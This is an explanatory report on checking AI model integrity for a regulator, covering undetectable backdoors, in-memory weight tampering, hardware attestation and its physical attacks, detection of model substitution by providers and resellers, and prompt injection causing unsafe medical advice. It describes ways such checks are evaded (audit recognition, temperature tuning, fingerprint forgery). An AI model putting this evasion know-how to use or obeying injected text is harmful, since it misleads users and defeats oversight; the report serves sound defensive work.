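Better scanners will still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors, no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. They proved this for two kinds of tester.

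The proof for a tester who can only query the model uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check for whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and the backdoor activates only if it is. Someone with the secret key can easily make such an input. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, so the backdoor stays hidden from this tester as long as the signature scheme is secure. The method works on any machine-learning model.

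The other result covers testers who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models built on random features, which are random numbers in the network that training does not change. The attacker tampers only with these numbers and uses the prescribed data and training method. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding hidden structure in noisy data are too hard for any practical computer, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

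Language models are not trained this way, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary fine-tuned model could hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. It still means that no amount of questioning can prove that a model has no backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about backdoors planted through the labels of poisoned training data. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it about as well, so an attacker cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both did no better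 than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has many inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which the regulator's office lacks. The result is about reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. Because the contractor delivers the weights, the office cannot use the proof to rule out a backdoor built that way.

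## Is the approved model the one running on the machine?

Suppose the regulator's office has verified the contractor's signature, read the build record and tested the model for backdoors. Those checks covered a file, but when the analyst asks about brake faults, the rented server uses a copy of the weights in its memory, and the office cannot see that copy. An administrator might have loaded last year's version by mistake, or a smaller model to save money. An intruder might have altered the copy after the server loaded it.

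In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), the security company Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between what a machine loaded and what is producing its answers. Software with enough privileges can change the weights in memory, as well as the standing instructions and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour).

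### Altering a model in memory

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated that a model's weights could be changed remotely on an NVIDIA platform. In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a news report from Taiwan, 何 (2026) writes that one altered model gave higher odds that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users don't notice it.

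The attacker first needs a high level of control over the server. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the layers that control a running model, including software, firmware (the built-in software of a hardware component), memory controllers and the small processors that manage a server. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An outsider would have to break in to get this control, but some of the data centre's administrators already have it.

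Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA's spokesperson still played down the danger, saying that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium replied in effect that the problem is not specific to NVIDIA, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings. Eclypsium sells tools for checking firmware, so it benefits from concern about firmware, but NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration hard to dismiss. The protections NVIDIA cited are reassuring only if they are switched on, so the office needs a way to check whether its own server has them on.

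### Hardware attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation lets someone at a distance check what a machine has loaded, using a report that the machine's chip signs. For the regulator's server, it would work like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a digest of each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. These digests are called measurements, and software that starts later cannot rewrite them.
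3. One of the measured programs loads the model, computes a digest of the weights and adds it to the measurements.
4. The office sends the server a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the measurements together with the challenge, and the server sends them to the office.
6. The office checks the signature and the challenge, then compares each measurement with an approved value. For the weights, that value can come from the signed manifest.
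7. If everything matches, the office lets the server start work, for example by sending it the key that decrypts the incident reports.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, express the central step as a formula:

report = Sign(secret key in the chip; digest of the code, challenge)

The challenge prevents replay. Without it, an administrator could save a good report on Friday, alter the server over the weekend and resend the report on Monday.

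The formula covers the code but not the weights, so the third step needs care. The office can rely on the digest of the weights only because it has approved the program that computed it. If an intruder replaced that program with one that always returned the expected digest, the measurement of the program would change.

NVIDIA describes a setup that keeps the model's weights encrypted until the machine passes a check. NVIDIA's attestation service compares a signed report from the graphics processor (GPU) and measurements from the main processor with a list of known good values. If they match, the protected machine receives the key to decrypt the model. This exchange typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests, but the report does not cover later changes to the machine.

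### One mismatch on Monday morning

In this invented result, the office has asked for a report before its staff arrive:

| Measured item | Where the approved value comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | The processor's maker | Match |
| GPU firmware | The GPU's maker | Match |
| Operating system and model-loading program | The office's own list | No match |
| Weights | The publisher's signed manifest | Match |

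The weights match, but an unapproved program computed their digest, so the office cannot rely on that match until it can explain the mismatch above it.

The measurement could have changed for a harmless reason, such as a security update the data centre installed on Saturday, but an intruder's software would also change it. The office has to get the update's digest from whoever released it, check that it accounts for the new value, and add it to the approved list. It has to do this for every update to the firmware, drivers and operating system.

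This upkeep may be one reason attestation is less common than its availability would suggest. VentureBeat reports on a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research company IDC. In the survey, 18% of organisations used confidential computing (running programs in hardware-protected environments) in production, and 57% were piloting it. Of the respondents, 84% had difficulty validating attestations and 75% reported a skills shortage.

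### Trusted execution environments

An attestation report made at start-up would be of little use if an administrator could edit the weights afterward. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this. Duddu and He describe two protections they provide alongside attestation. Isolation stops outside software from reading or writing the protected program, except through a few defined channels. Protected memory is encrypted, and the hardware checks its integrity.

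Rented servers usually run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing the same hardware. Software called a hypervisor creates and controls them, and can normally read and change everything inside them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor and from the administrators who run it.

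Large models also need a GPU, and data that leaves the protected processor for an unprotected GPU is exposed again. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own protected mode, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that it works only in combination with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. An office that wants to protect the entire model therefore needs both, and should ask for measurements from both.

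These environments reduce the number of people the office has to trust, but some remain.

| Person or component | Does the office have to trust it? |
|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPU | Yes. They design the isolation and vouch for the signing keys |
| Whoever checks the attestation report | Yes, unless the office checks it itself. NVIDIA offers a checking service for its own chips |
| Suppliers of the approved values | Yes. A wrong value on the list would let a bad program pass |
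| Software inside the protected environment | Yes. Attestation identifies it but does not find its flaws |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | No |
| Other customers on the same server | No |
| Storage and network | Not for integrity, though a failure could still stop the service |
| People who can open the server | Yes, in practice, because of the physical attacks described below |

Spoczynski and Melara assume the same division for their own system, but they also trust certificate authorities and time services. They treat the hypervisor, the storage and the model repositories as possibly hostile. They also warn that altered GPU firmware could supply false measurements, which is why an attestation that skips the firmware is weak.

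### The cost of protection

The extra time depends heavily on the hardware. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured it on an eight-core Arm processor of the kind used in phones. Running an entire language model inside the protected environment increased the time per token by an average of 473% with 4-bit weights and 626% with 8-bit weights, so each token took roughly six to seven times as long. Arm's standard protected area has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, so the device has to move a model of several gigabytes through it in pieces.

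Data-centre hardware does not have this bottleneck, because the protected virtual machine and GPU can hold the whole model. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs by the company Phala Network, the slowdown was below 7% for most typical language-model queries. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and large models barely slowed down. A rail regulator that produces one ranked list on a Monday would not notice a delay of that size.

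Purely cryptographic methods can also protect a computation on an untrusted machine, without special hardware. According to Duddu and He, these methods take hundreds of seconds per token, which is too slow for a tool that has to read a thousand reports a week.

### Hashing very large models on the GPU

Hashing the weights on the main processor, as in the third step of attestation, is slow and leaves time for tampering before they reach the GPU. In October 2025 Spoczynski and Melara proposed doing the hashing on the GPU itself:

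1. The server copies the weights into the GPU's memory.
2. The GPU hashes them in parallel blocks, as in Gan and Ghodsi's system.
3. It combines the blocks' digests pair by pair into one digest for the whole model, as Sigstore's transparency log does with its entries. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. The software compares that digest with the approved one, and the GPU runs the model from the copy it has just hashed.

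This is quicker partly because a GPU can read its memory at a terabyte per second or more, while an ordinary processor manages about 100 gigabytes per second. Spoczynski and Melara give a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That seems optimistic for many GPUs, because at one terabyte per second, reading alone takes a millisecond per gigabyte.

The tree also saves work after a legitimate change. If a model has 1,024 blocks and fine-tuning alters one of them, the GPU can hash that block and recompute ten combined digests instead of rehashing the whole model. When the office is looking for tampering, the GPU still has to hash every block, because the office doesn't know which ones an intruder might have changed.

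Fast hashing makes it practical to check a model repeatedly while it runs. In one example configuration, the software checks every 30 seconds, so an alteration could affect half a minute of answers before it was detected. If the office checked only at start-up, an alteration could affect weeks of answers.

When Spoczynski and Melara published the design, the faster hashing worked, but hardware attestation of the result depended on TDX Connect, a planned Intel feature that extends a protected virtual machine to an attached GPU. Without attestation, an intruder who controls the machine could change the hashing program so that it always returns the approved digest. This dependency now seems to be less of an obstacle. In September 2026, Duddu and He wrote that Intel's environment supported GPUs and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon offered the necessary capabilities in their clouds.

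### Checking a few layers at a time

AttestLLM also checks a running model, but it samples the layers instead of examining all of them. It is intended for phones and similar devices whose maker wants to stop a reseller from swapping the installed model for another. Before the device ships, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a hidden pattern, called a watermark. The device then checks the model as it generates text:

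1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the protected environment starts a check.
2. The protected environment picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them in.
3. It runs stored inputs through each of those layers and looks for the watermark in the output.
4. If any watermark is wrong, the device blocks the model.

The paper works through an example with Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers. An attacker has altered four of them, and each check covers four. The attacker escapes a check if all four sampled layers come from the 32 that are still intact:

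32/36 × 31/35 × 30/34 × 29/33 ≈ 0.61

So a single check misses the alteration 61% of the time. A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten checks, and the chance that all ten miss it is 0.61^10, or about 0.007.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checks are independent, so that the layers sampled in one check do not affect which are sampled in the next. It also assumes that the altered layers stay altered throughout. If a faulty random-number generator picked the same four layers every time, ten checks would be no better than one, and the attacker would still escape detection with probability 0.61. An attacker who could predict the choice might escape even more often by restoring the original layers just before each check. To prevent this, AttestLLM makes its random choice inside the protected environment and monitors the memory pages that hold the model for changes.

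Instead of choosing layers independently for each check, the device could work through all 36 in a secret order, four at a time. It would reach every layer in nine checks and be certain to sample a lasting alteration. But towards the end of each round, an attacker who had seen the earlier choices could work out which layers were left.

The result also depends on how many layers the attacker alters. Applying the same formula to other cases gives:

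| Altered layers, out of 36 | Chance of escaping one check | Chance of escaping ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

An attacker who needs to change only one layer has nearly a one-in-three chance of going undetected for the whole conversation. Bringing that chance below 1% would take 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens. Short answers also make alterations easier to miss because they allow fewer checks. If four layers are altered and the regulator's ranked list is 200 tokens long, the list is complete after two checks, and both miss the alteration 37% of the time.

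These calculations assume that a check always detects an altered layer when it samples one. In a test on Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues retrained four of the 32 layers on a dataset of toxic conversations, and all four failed the check. All 32 failed when they retrained the whole model. But a watermark is less sensitive than a digest and might survive a change to a single weight. The paper does not test changes that small.

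AttestLLM added 8.3% to 9.3% to the time per token, far less than running the whole model in the protected environment would. But it depends on more of the device being secure, including the operating system, which Geller describes as part of the easiest target on a server. It would therefore suit a regulator that issues tablets to its inspectors better than one that rents a server from a company it has no reason to trust.

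### Flipped bits

Some attacks corrupt memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. The best-known family is called Rowhammer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but must run a program on the same hardware. Another customer of a shared server may be able to do this.

Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. The office would notice such a severe failure at once. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms this is sabotage, while the altered medical advice in Eclypsium's demonstration is closer to subversion and much harder to notice.

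NVIDIA responded to these attacks with error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair some errors. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected, and Nvidia workstation GPUs are firmly* (Amir, 2026) describes newer research, called GPUThor, that casts doubt on this defence for the company's workstation GPUs. An office that shares a GPU with strangers should therefore not treat error correction as a complete defence. Renting the whole GPU keeps other customers off it, which removes the easiest way to carry out the attack.

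An attestation made at start-up would not detect a bit in the model's weights that flipped later. Rehashing all the weights would reveal the change, provided the GPU read the corrupted memory to compute the hash.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Trusted execution environments are weaker against people with physical access. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected environments of fully updated Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. They needed to open the server and control its operating system.

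Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the report will pass every step of the office's check. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's protected mode, because it relies on the main processor's environment. A few weeks earlier, another team had published Battering RAM, a related attack that used a device costing about $50.

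Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. That is a legitimate design choice, but customers can easily miss it when a product is sold on the promise that they need not trust the data centre. Such an environment still protects the regulator against a remote administrator, an intruder from the internet or another customer, but not reliably against a technician who has time alone with the machine and control of its software.

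The office can reduce this risk with ordinary physical security. It could keep the server in its own locked room, or ask the data centre who can reach the machine, whether two people have to be present when someone opens it, and how the centre records visits. It could also accept attestation reports only from chips it has registered in advance, so that a key stolen from another server would be useless to an attacker.

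### What a matching report proves

If the signature is genuine and the values match, the office knows that a particular chip loaded specific software and weights. This rules out a wrong version, a cheaper substitute and a file altered before loading. Some providers of online models now offer customers attestation for the same reason.

The report shows which model is running, but not whether that model can be trusted. If the weights contained a backdoor when the contractor signed them, the model will still pass every time, as it would with a signature check. The protected environment will also protect the backdoor, since nobody outside can change the weights.

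The match also covers only what the software measured. The office should hash the standing instructions along with the weights, because changing one line of them can affect the answers as much as changing the model. But nobody can approve the digests of incident reports in advance, because new reports arrive every day. An attested server will process a forged report exactly as it processes a real one.

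## What can a customer check about a model reached only through an online service?

The rail regulator's office summarises manufacturers' bulletins with a commercial model that runs on someone else's machines. The office doesn't have the model's files, so it can't hash them or compare the weights with an earlier version. Unless the provider offers attestation, which would supply a report from the chip, the office can learn about the model only from its answers and the few details the provider sends with them.

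Model substitution means serving a customer a model other than the one promised, or an altered version of it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could substitute a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. The obvious motive is to save money, but a provider might also reroute requests because the promised model is overloaded. A provider can use the substitute for only some of the answers, a practice *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution.

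Customers who buy through a reseller must also trust the reseller. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, point out that encryption does not protect against the reseller, which decrypts each request before passing it on. The reseller can change the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer.

### Asking the model its name

Cai and colleagues asked several models to identify themselves and their developer, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer, which a smaller or quantised version would also give. Answers about size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. The researchers then gave three models from other companies a standing instruction that described them as Meta's Llama. Correct identification fell sharply, although some models' answers occasionally contradicted the instruction.

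Most services also return a model name in a separate field, but the service itself fills in that field. One of the resellers Wu and colleagues studied returned two different names for the same requested model.

Standard benchmarks are also a weak check on whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of quantised models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

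### Comparing many answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to compare large sets of answers. Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

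In their version of the test, Cai and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To decide how large a result is suspicious, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the test flags the service.

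The test needs only the service's answers and a trusted source of reference answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried it on services they had set up, using 600 requests. The test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

Quantised copies are harder to detect. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the test usually failed to detect 8-bit copies of smaller models. It did better on larger models, but only when most of the answers came from the copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the rate expected for a service that uses only the advertised model.

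### Comparing token probabilities

Before a model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return these probabilities for the output token or for the few most likely tokens. A customer with a copy of the weights can compute the same probabilities and compare them with those the service returns. This is more sensitive than comparing text, because quantisation can shift the probabilities without changing the output token.

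Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, but they give no error rates for it. They found that the probabilities also vary with the type of graphics processor and the software, especially for the first few tokens. A provider can prevent the check by not returning the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned up to 20 per token and Anthropic returned none.

A related check uses only the text of the answers and a copy of the weights. The tester calculates the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens under the reference model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that this check is easy to defeat. They adjusted a quantised model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until its cross-entropy matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance.

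### Fingerprinting

A customer can use fingerprinting to try to identify the model from its answers to chosen questions. The tool LLMmap sends a set of crafted questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose numbers are closest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested it on services they had set up, with 100 queries to each. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. None of these substitutions involved a quantised copy of the promised model.

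Wu and colleagues used a simpler statistic, the difference in accuracy between the official model and the reseller's model. They chose 25 questions that the official model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, and asked each one five times. They estimated how well this detects dilution by mixing official answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from cheaper models.

| Share of answers replaced | Claude Haiku 4.5 detected | GLM-4.5-Flash detected | GPT-6 Luna detected |
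|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 53.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated comparisons of official answers with each other. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheaper models' answers. Even with that advantage, a reseller could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper related model, and almost always pass. Fingerprints can also be forged. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

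### Recomputing a sample of answers

A customer who has the weights can also repeat some of the provider's work. The simplest check is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and see whether the customer's output is identical to the provider's. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on two small models, and the online services' answers never exactly matched the ones they generated themselves. Small rounding differences can change one token, which may change everything after it.

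Exact matching can work if both sides use the same hardware, software and source of randomness. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results from 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor. A different type of processor gave slightly different numbers.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, allows for such differences. It relies on the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random values. The check works like this:

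1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed seed and agreed settings.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and gets a score for every possible token at each position.
3. It adds the random noise that the seed produces: total = score + temperature × noise. The token with the highest total is the one the model should have chosen.
4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The result is zero if the provider chose the expected token.
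5. It caps extreme differences, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with the range for honest services.

Suppose the verifier's totals for "worn" and "sound" are 5.31 and 5.30. If the provider chose "sound", the difference is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider chose a token with a total of 3.10, the difference is 2.21, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

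In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method distinguished 4-bit quantised models from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting smaller changes, such as compression of the temporary data a model keeps while generating text, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The verifier can therefore afford the check, but needs the model's weights. The office could check a company that hosts a model with published weights for it, but not the closed commercial model that reads its bulletins. The provider also has to let customers set the random seed. Checks at temperature zero don't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

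### When an honest change looks like substitution

A provider can change how a model behaves without changing the model, for example by turning off its reasoning before it answers, adjusting the temperature or adding a standing instruction. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six earlier methods for checking which model a service runs. The test used an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B, a model with published weights, in nine legitimate configurations. Every method wrongly flagged at least one configuration. Model equality testing and two others flagged the service every time reasoning was off.

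These methods compare the service with the model in a single configuration, so any change in configuration counts as evidence of substitution. Collecting more data makes this worse. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with one reference configuration, the false alarm rate for the models with published weights rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the data.

CertClaim, their alternative, starts with a list of the configurations the provider is allowed to use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one and records how it behaves, then gives the suspect service similar coding tasks and a separate set of probe questions. For each configuration, it calculates a p-value, roughly the chance that an honest service in that configuration would look at least this unusual. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if

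largest p-value across all permitted configurations ≤ 0.05.

An honest provider should therefore pass if its configuration is on the list, while a dishonest one has to match a single configuration on every kind of evidence.

Lu and colleagues tested this on eight models, in 18 combinations of model, task set and agent software. With six task runs per audit plus the probe questions, CertClaim detected an average of 97% of substitutes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Most of the substitutes it missed were blends of the coding model Devstral with an earlier version of itself.

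### Can a determined provider still cheat?

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method could reliably detect model substitution by a determined provider. CertClaim is a large improvement on the methods they tested, but it does not overturn that conclusion. When the provider recognised half of the probe questions of one important type and had the genuine model answer them, CertClaim detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B only 15% of the time. When the provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper model, a single audit detected the substitution 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the promised model.

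A provider could also learn to recognise audits. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple classifier identified at least 99.6% of audits built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those whose tasks came from the same real software projects as other customers' requests. The regulator's office could therefore test its service with real bulletins mixed in with its normal work. But Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim only on coding agents, so its error rates may not apply to summaries of technical documents.

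An auditor can do more if the provider cooperates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, have the auditor choose a secret list of words for each model. A small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning that accompanies an answer. The auditor then counts them:

z = (number of listed words − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

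The expected number and standard deviation come from genuine summaries. If z is too low, another model probably wrote the summary. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught at least 87% of substitutions for every pair of models in the main tests, and nearly all for most pairs.

The main tests used only models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate the genuine summaries passed 63% of the time. The check also covers only the summary, so a provider could use the promised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

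For closed models, Lu and colleagues took their reference answers from the developer's own service. This makes sense when checking a reseller, but a customer who buys directly from the developer has nothing independent to compare with. That customer can still save the answers to a fixed set of prompts and rerun the prompts every month. A difference in the answers would show that something had changed, but would not identify the change.

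### What resellers deliver

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published tests of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Their accuracy test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the developers and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the resellers were not a random sample.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. It flagged six resellers both times, but seven of the 35 reseller-model combinations gained or lost a flag. One reseller that charged the official price passed the test for Astra in the first round and failed it in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This could mean that some requests went to an older model.

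Added instructions or different settings could also lower accuracy, so Wu and colleagues do not claim to have proved substitution. For identical requests, five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The resellers may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently. Hidden instructions would worry a regulator as much as a cheaper model would.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, fingerprinted models from ten resellers, using 275 answers per model. Their classifier recognised 97.1% of the official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. It recognised the same share for one reseller, but only 34.9% and 13.1% for two others.

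Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three of these resellers, and 11 of the 24 failed the fingerprint test. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. A hospital that relied on the fingerprint test alone would have missed this fall in accuracy on medical questions, so customers should also test a service on their own work.

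### Anthropic's three faults

Buying directly from the developer avoids resellers but does not guarantee consistent quality. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's own systems made its Claude models worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The odd characters included Thai or Chinese ones in answers to English prompts, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

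Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that one fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that a routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and that the problems first looked like normal variation. Users complained, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

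The routing fault was not caused by an attack, and customers were still requesting the same model by the same name. A customer using model equality testing might well have missed the fault, since in Cai and colleagues' experiment the test could not detect quantisation when it affected 20% of answers. Misrouting may change answers more than quantisation does, but even in the worst hour only 16% of requests were misrouted.

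The provider can catch such faults more easily because it has the weights. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, simulated a fault in which 1% of tokens were chosen at random from the most likely ones. Token-DiFR detected it in Llama 3.1 8B with a modest amount of text. For a larger Qwen model, the standard version missed the mildest form of the fault, but a version that gave more weight to rare, large differences caught it.

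### What to put in the contract

The office can use its contract to get information that testing can't reveal. Cai and colleagues want providers to disclose exact model versions, including any quantisation, and to offer token probabilities and possibly attestation. The other studies suggest further details to ask for.

| Term | What the provider should agree to | How the office can use it |
|---|---|---|
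| Fixed version | Serve one dated version at a stated precision, and list the permitted settings and standing instructions | Compare new answers with saved ones, knowing which settings may differ |
| Notice of changes | Announce changes before they take effect, and report faults with their dates and the share of requests affected | Rerun its tests before relying on the new version, and redo summaries from the affected dates |
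| Token probabilities | Return them with each answer and, where possible, let the customer set the seed | Look for small shifts on saved prompts, or recompute answers if it has the weights |
| Attestation | Provide a fresh signed report covering the weights, software and standing instructions | Check what the machine loaded |

Attestation is the most valuable of these terms for a closed model, because it lets the office check the digest of the weights without having the weights themselves. It also slows the provider's service only slightly on data-centre hardware.

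If the office has to use a reseller, it also needs a record of what the reseller changed. Wu and colleagues recommend that this record list the requested model, any additions to the input and the tokens billed, and separate the developer's output from later edits. A developer's signature on the original answer would not show what the reseller added to the request.

The office still needs to run its own monthly tests, because a fixed-version clause would not have prevented Anthropic's faults and a notice clause helps only once the provider knows something is wrong. If no provider of a closed model accepts these terms, the office could use a model with published weights for the bulletins, either on its own server or through a host that lets it set the seed and recompute a sample of the answers.

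## How can the instructions, documents and memory given to the model be checked?

A contract and a signed report from the chip can assure the rail regulator's office that the right model is answering. The answer can still be corrupted by the text in the model's context. The model uses a false maintenance record as evidence, and it may follow an instruction in a bulletin as if the office had written it, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) add in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that models cannot reliably tell where a piece of text came from.

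Prompt injection means planting text that a model will take as an instruction. *MPIB*, a set of medical test cases (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), distinguishes direct injection, through the user's request, from indirect injection, through documents that the system retrieves.

Text hidden in a model's input can make its medical advice unsafe. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model and added hidden text to half of them. Some of this text was fabricated evidence, such as an invented meta-analysis. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations and 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. In a smaller test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four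 times out of five.

Newer models have since replaced the models tested. The researchers put the text into the patient's own message to imitate malicious code in a web browser. The experiment therefore does not show how easily an attacker could get the text into a document store, which depends on who can write to each part of the context.

| Part of the context | What it contains | Who can write to it at the regulator's office |
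|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Rules that apply to every request | IT staff, the contractor, and anyone with their passwords |
| User's request | The analyst's question | The analyst, and any software between the analyst and the model |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from incident reports, manuals and bulletins | Train operators, maintenance firms and manufacturers |
| Tool descriptions | Text that tells the model what each tool does and when to use it | Whoever makes or hosts the tool |
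| Tool results | Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a database entry | The tool's maker, and anyone who can edit what the tool reads |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The model itself, using text from any of the other rows |

The standing instructions and tool descriptions change rarely, so a person can approve every version. Incident reports need a different kind of check because more than a thousand arrive each week from people outside the office.

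### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that the "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

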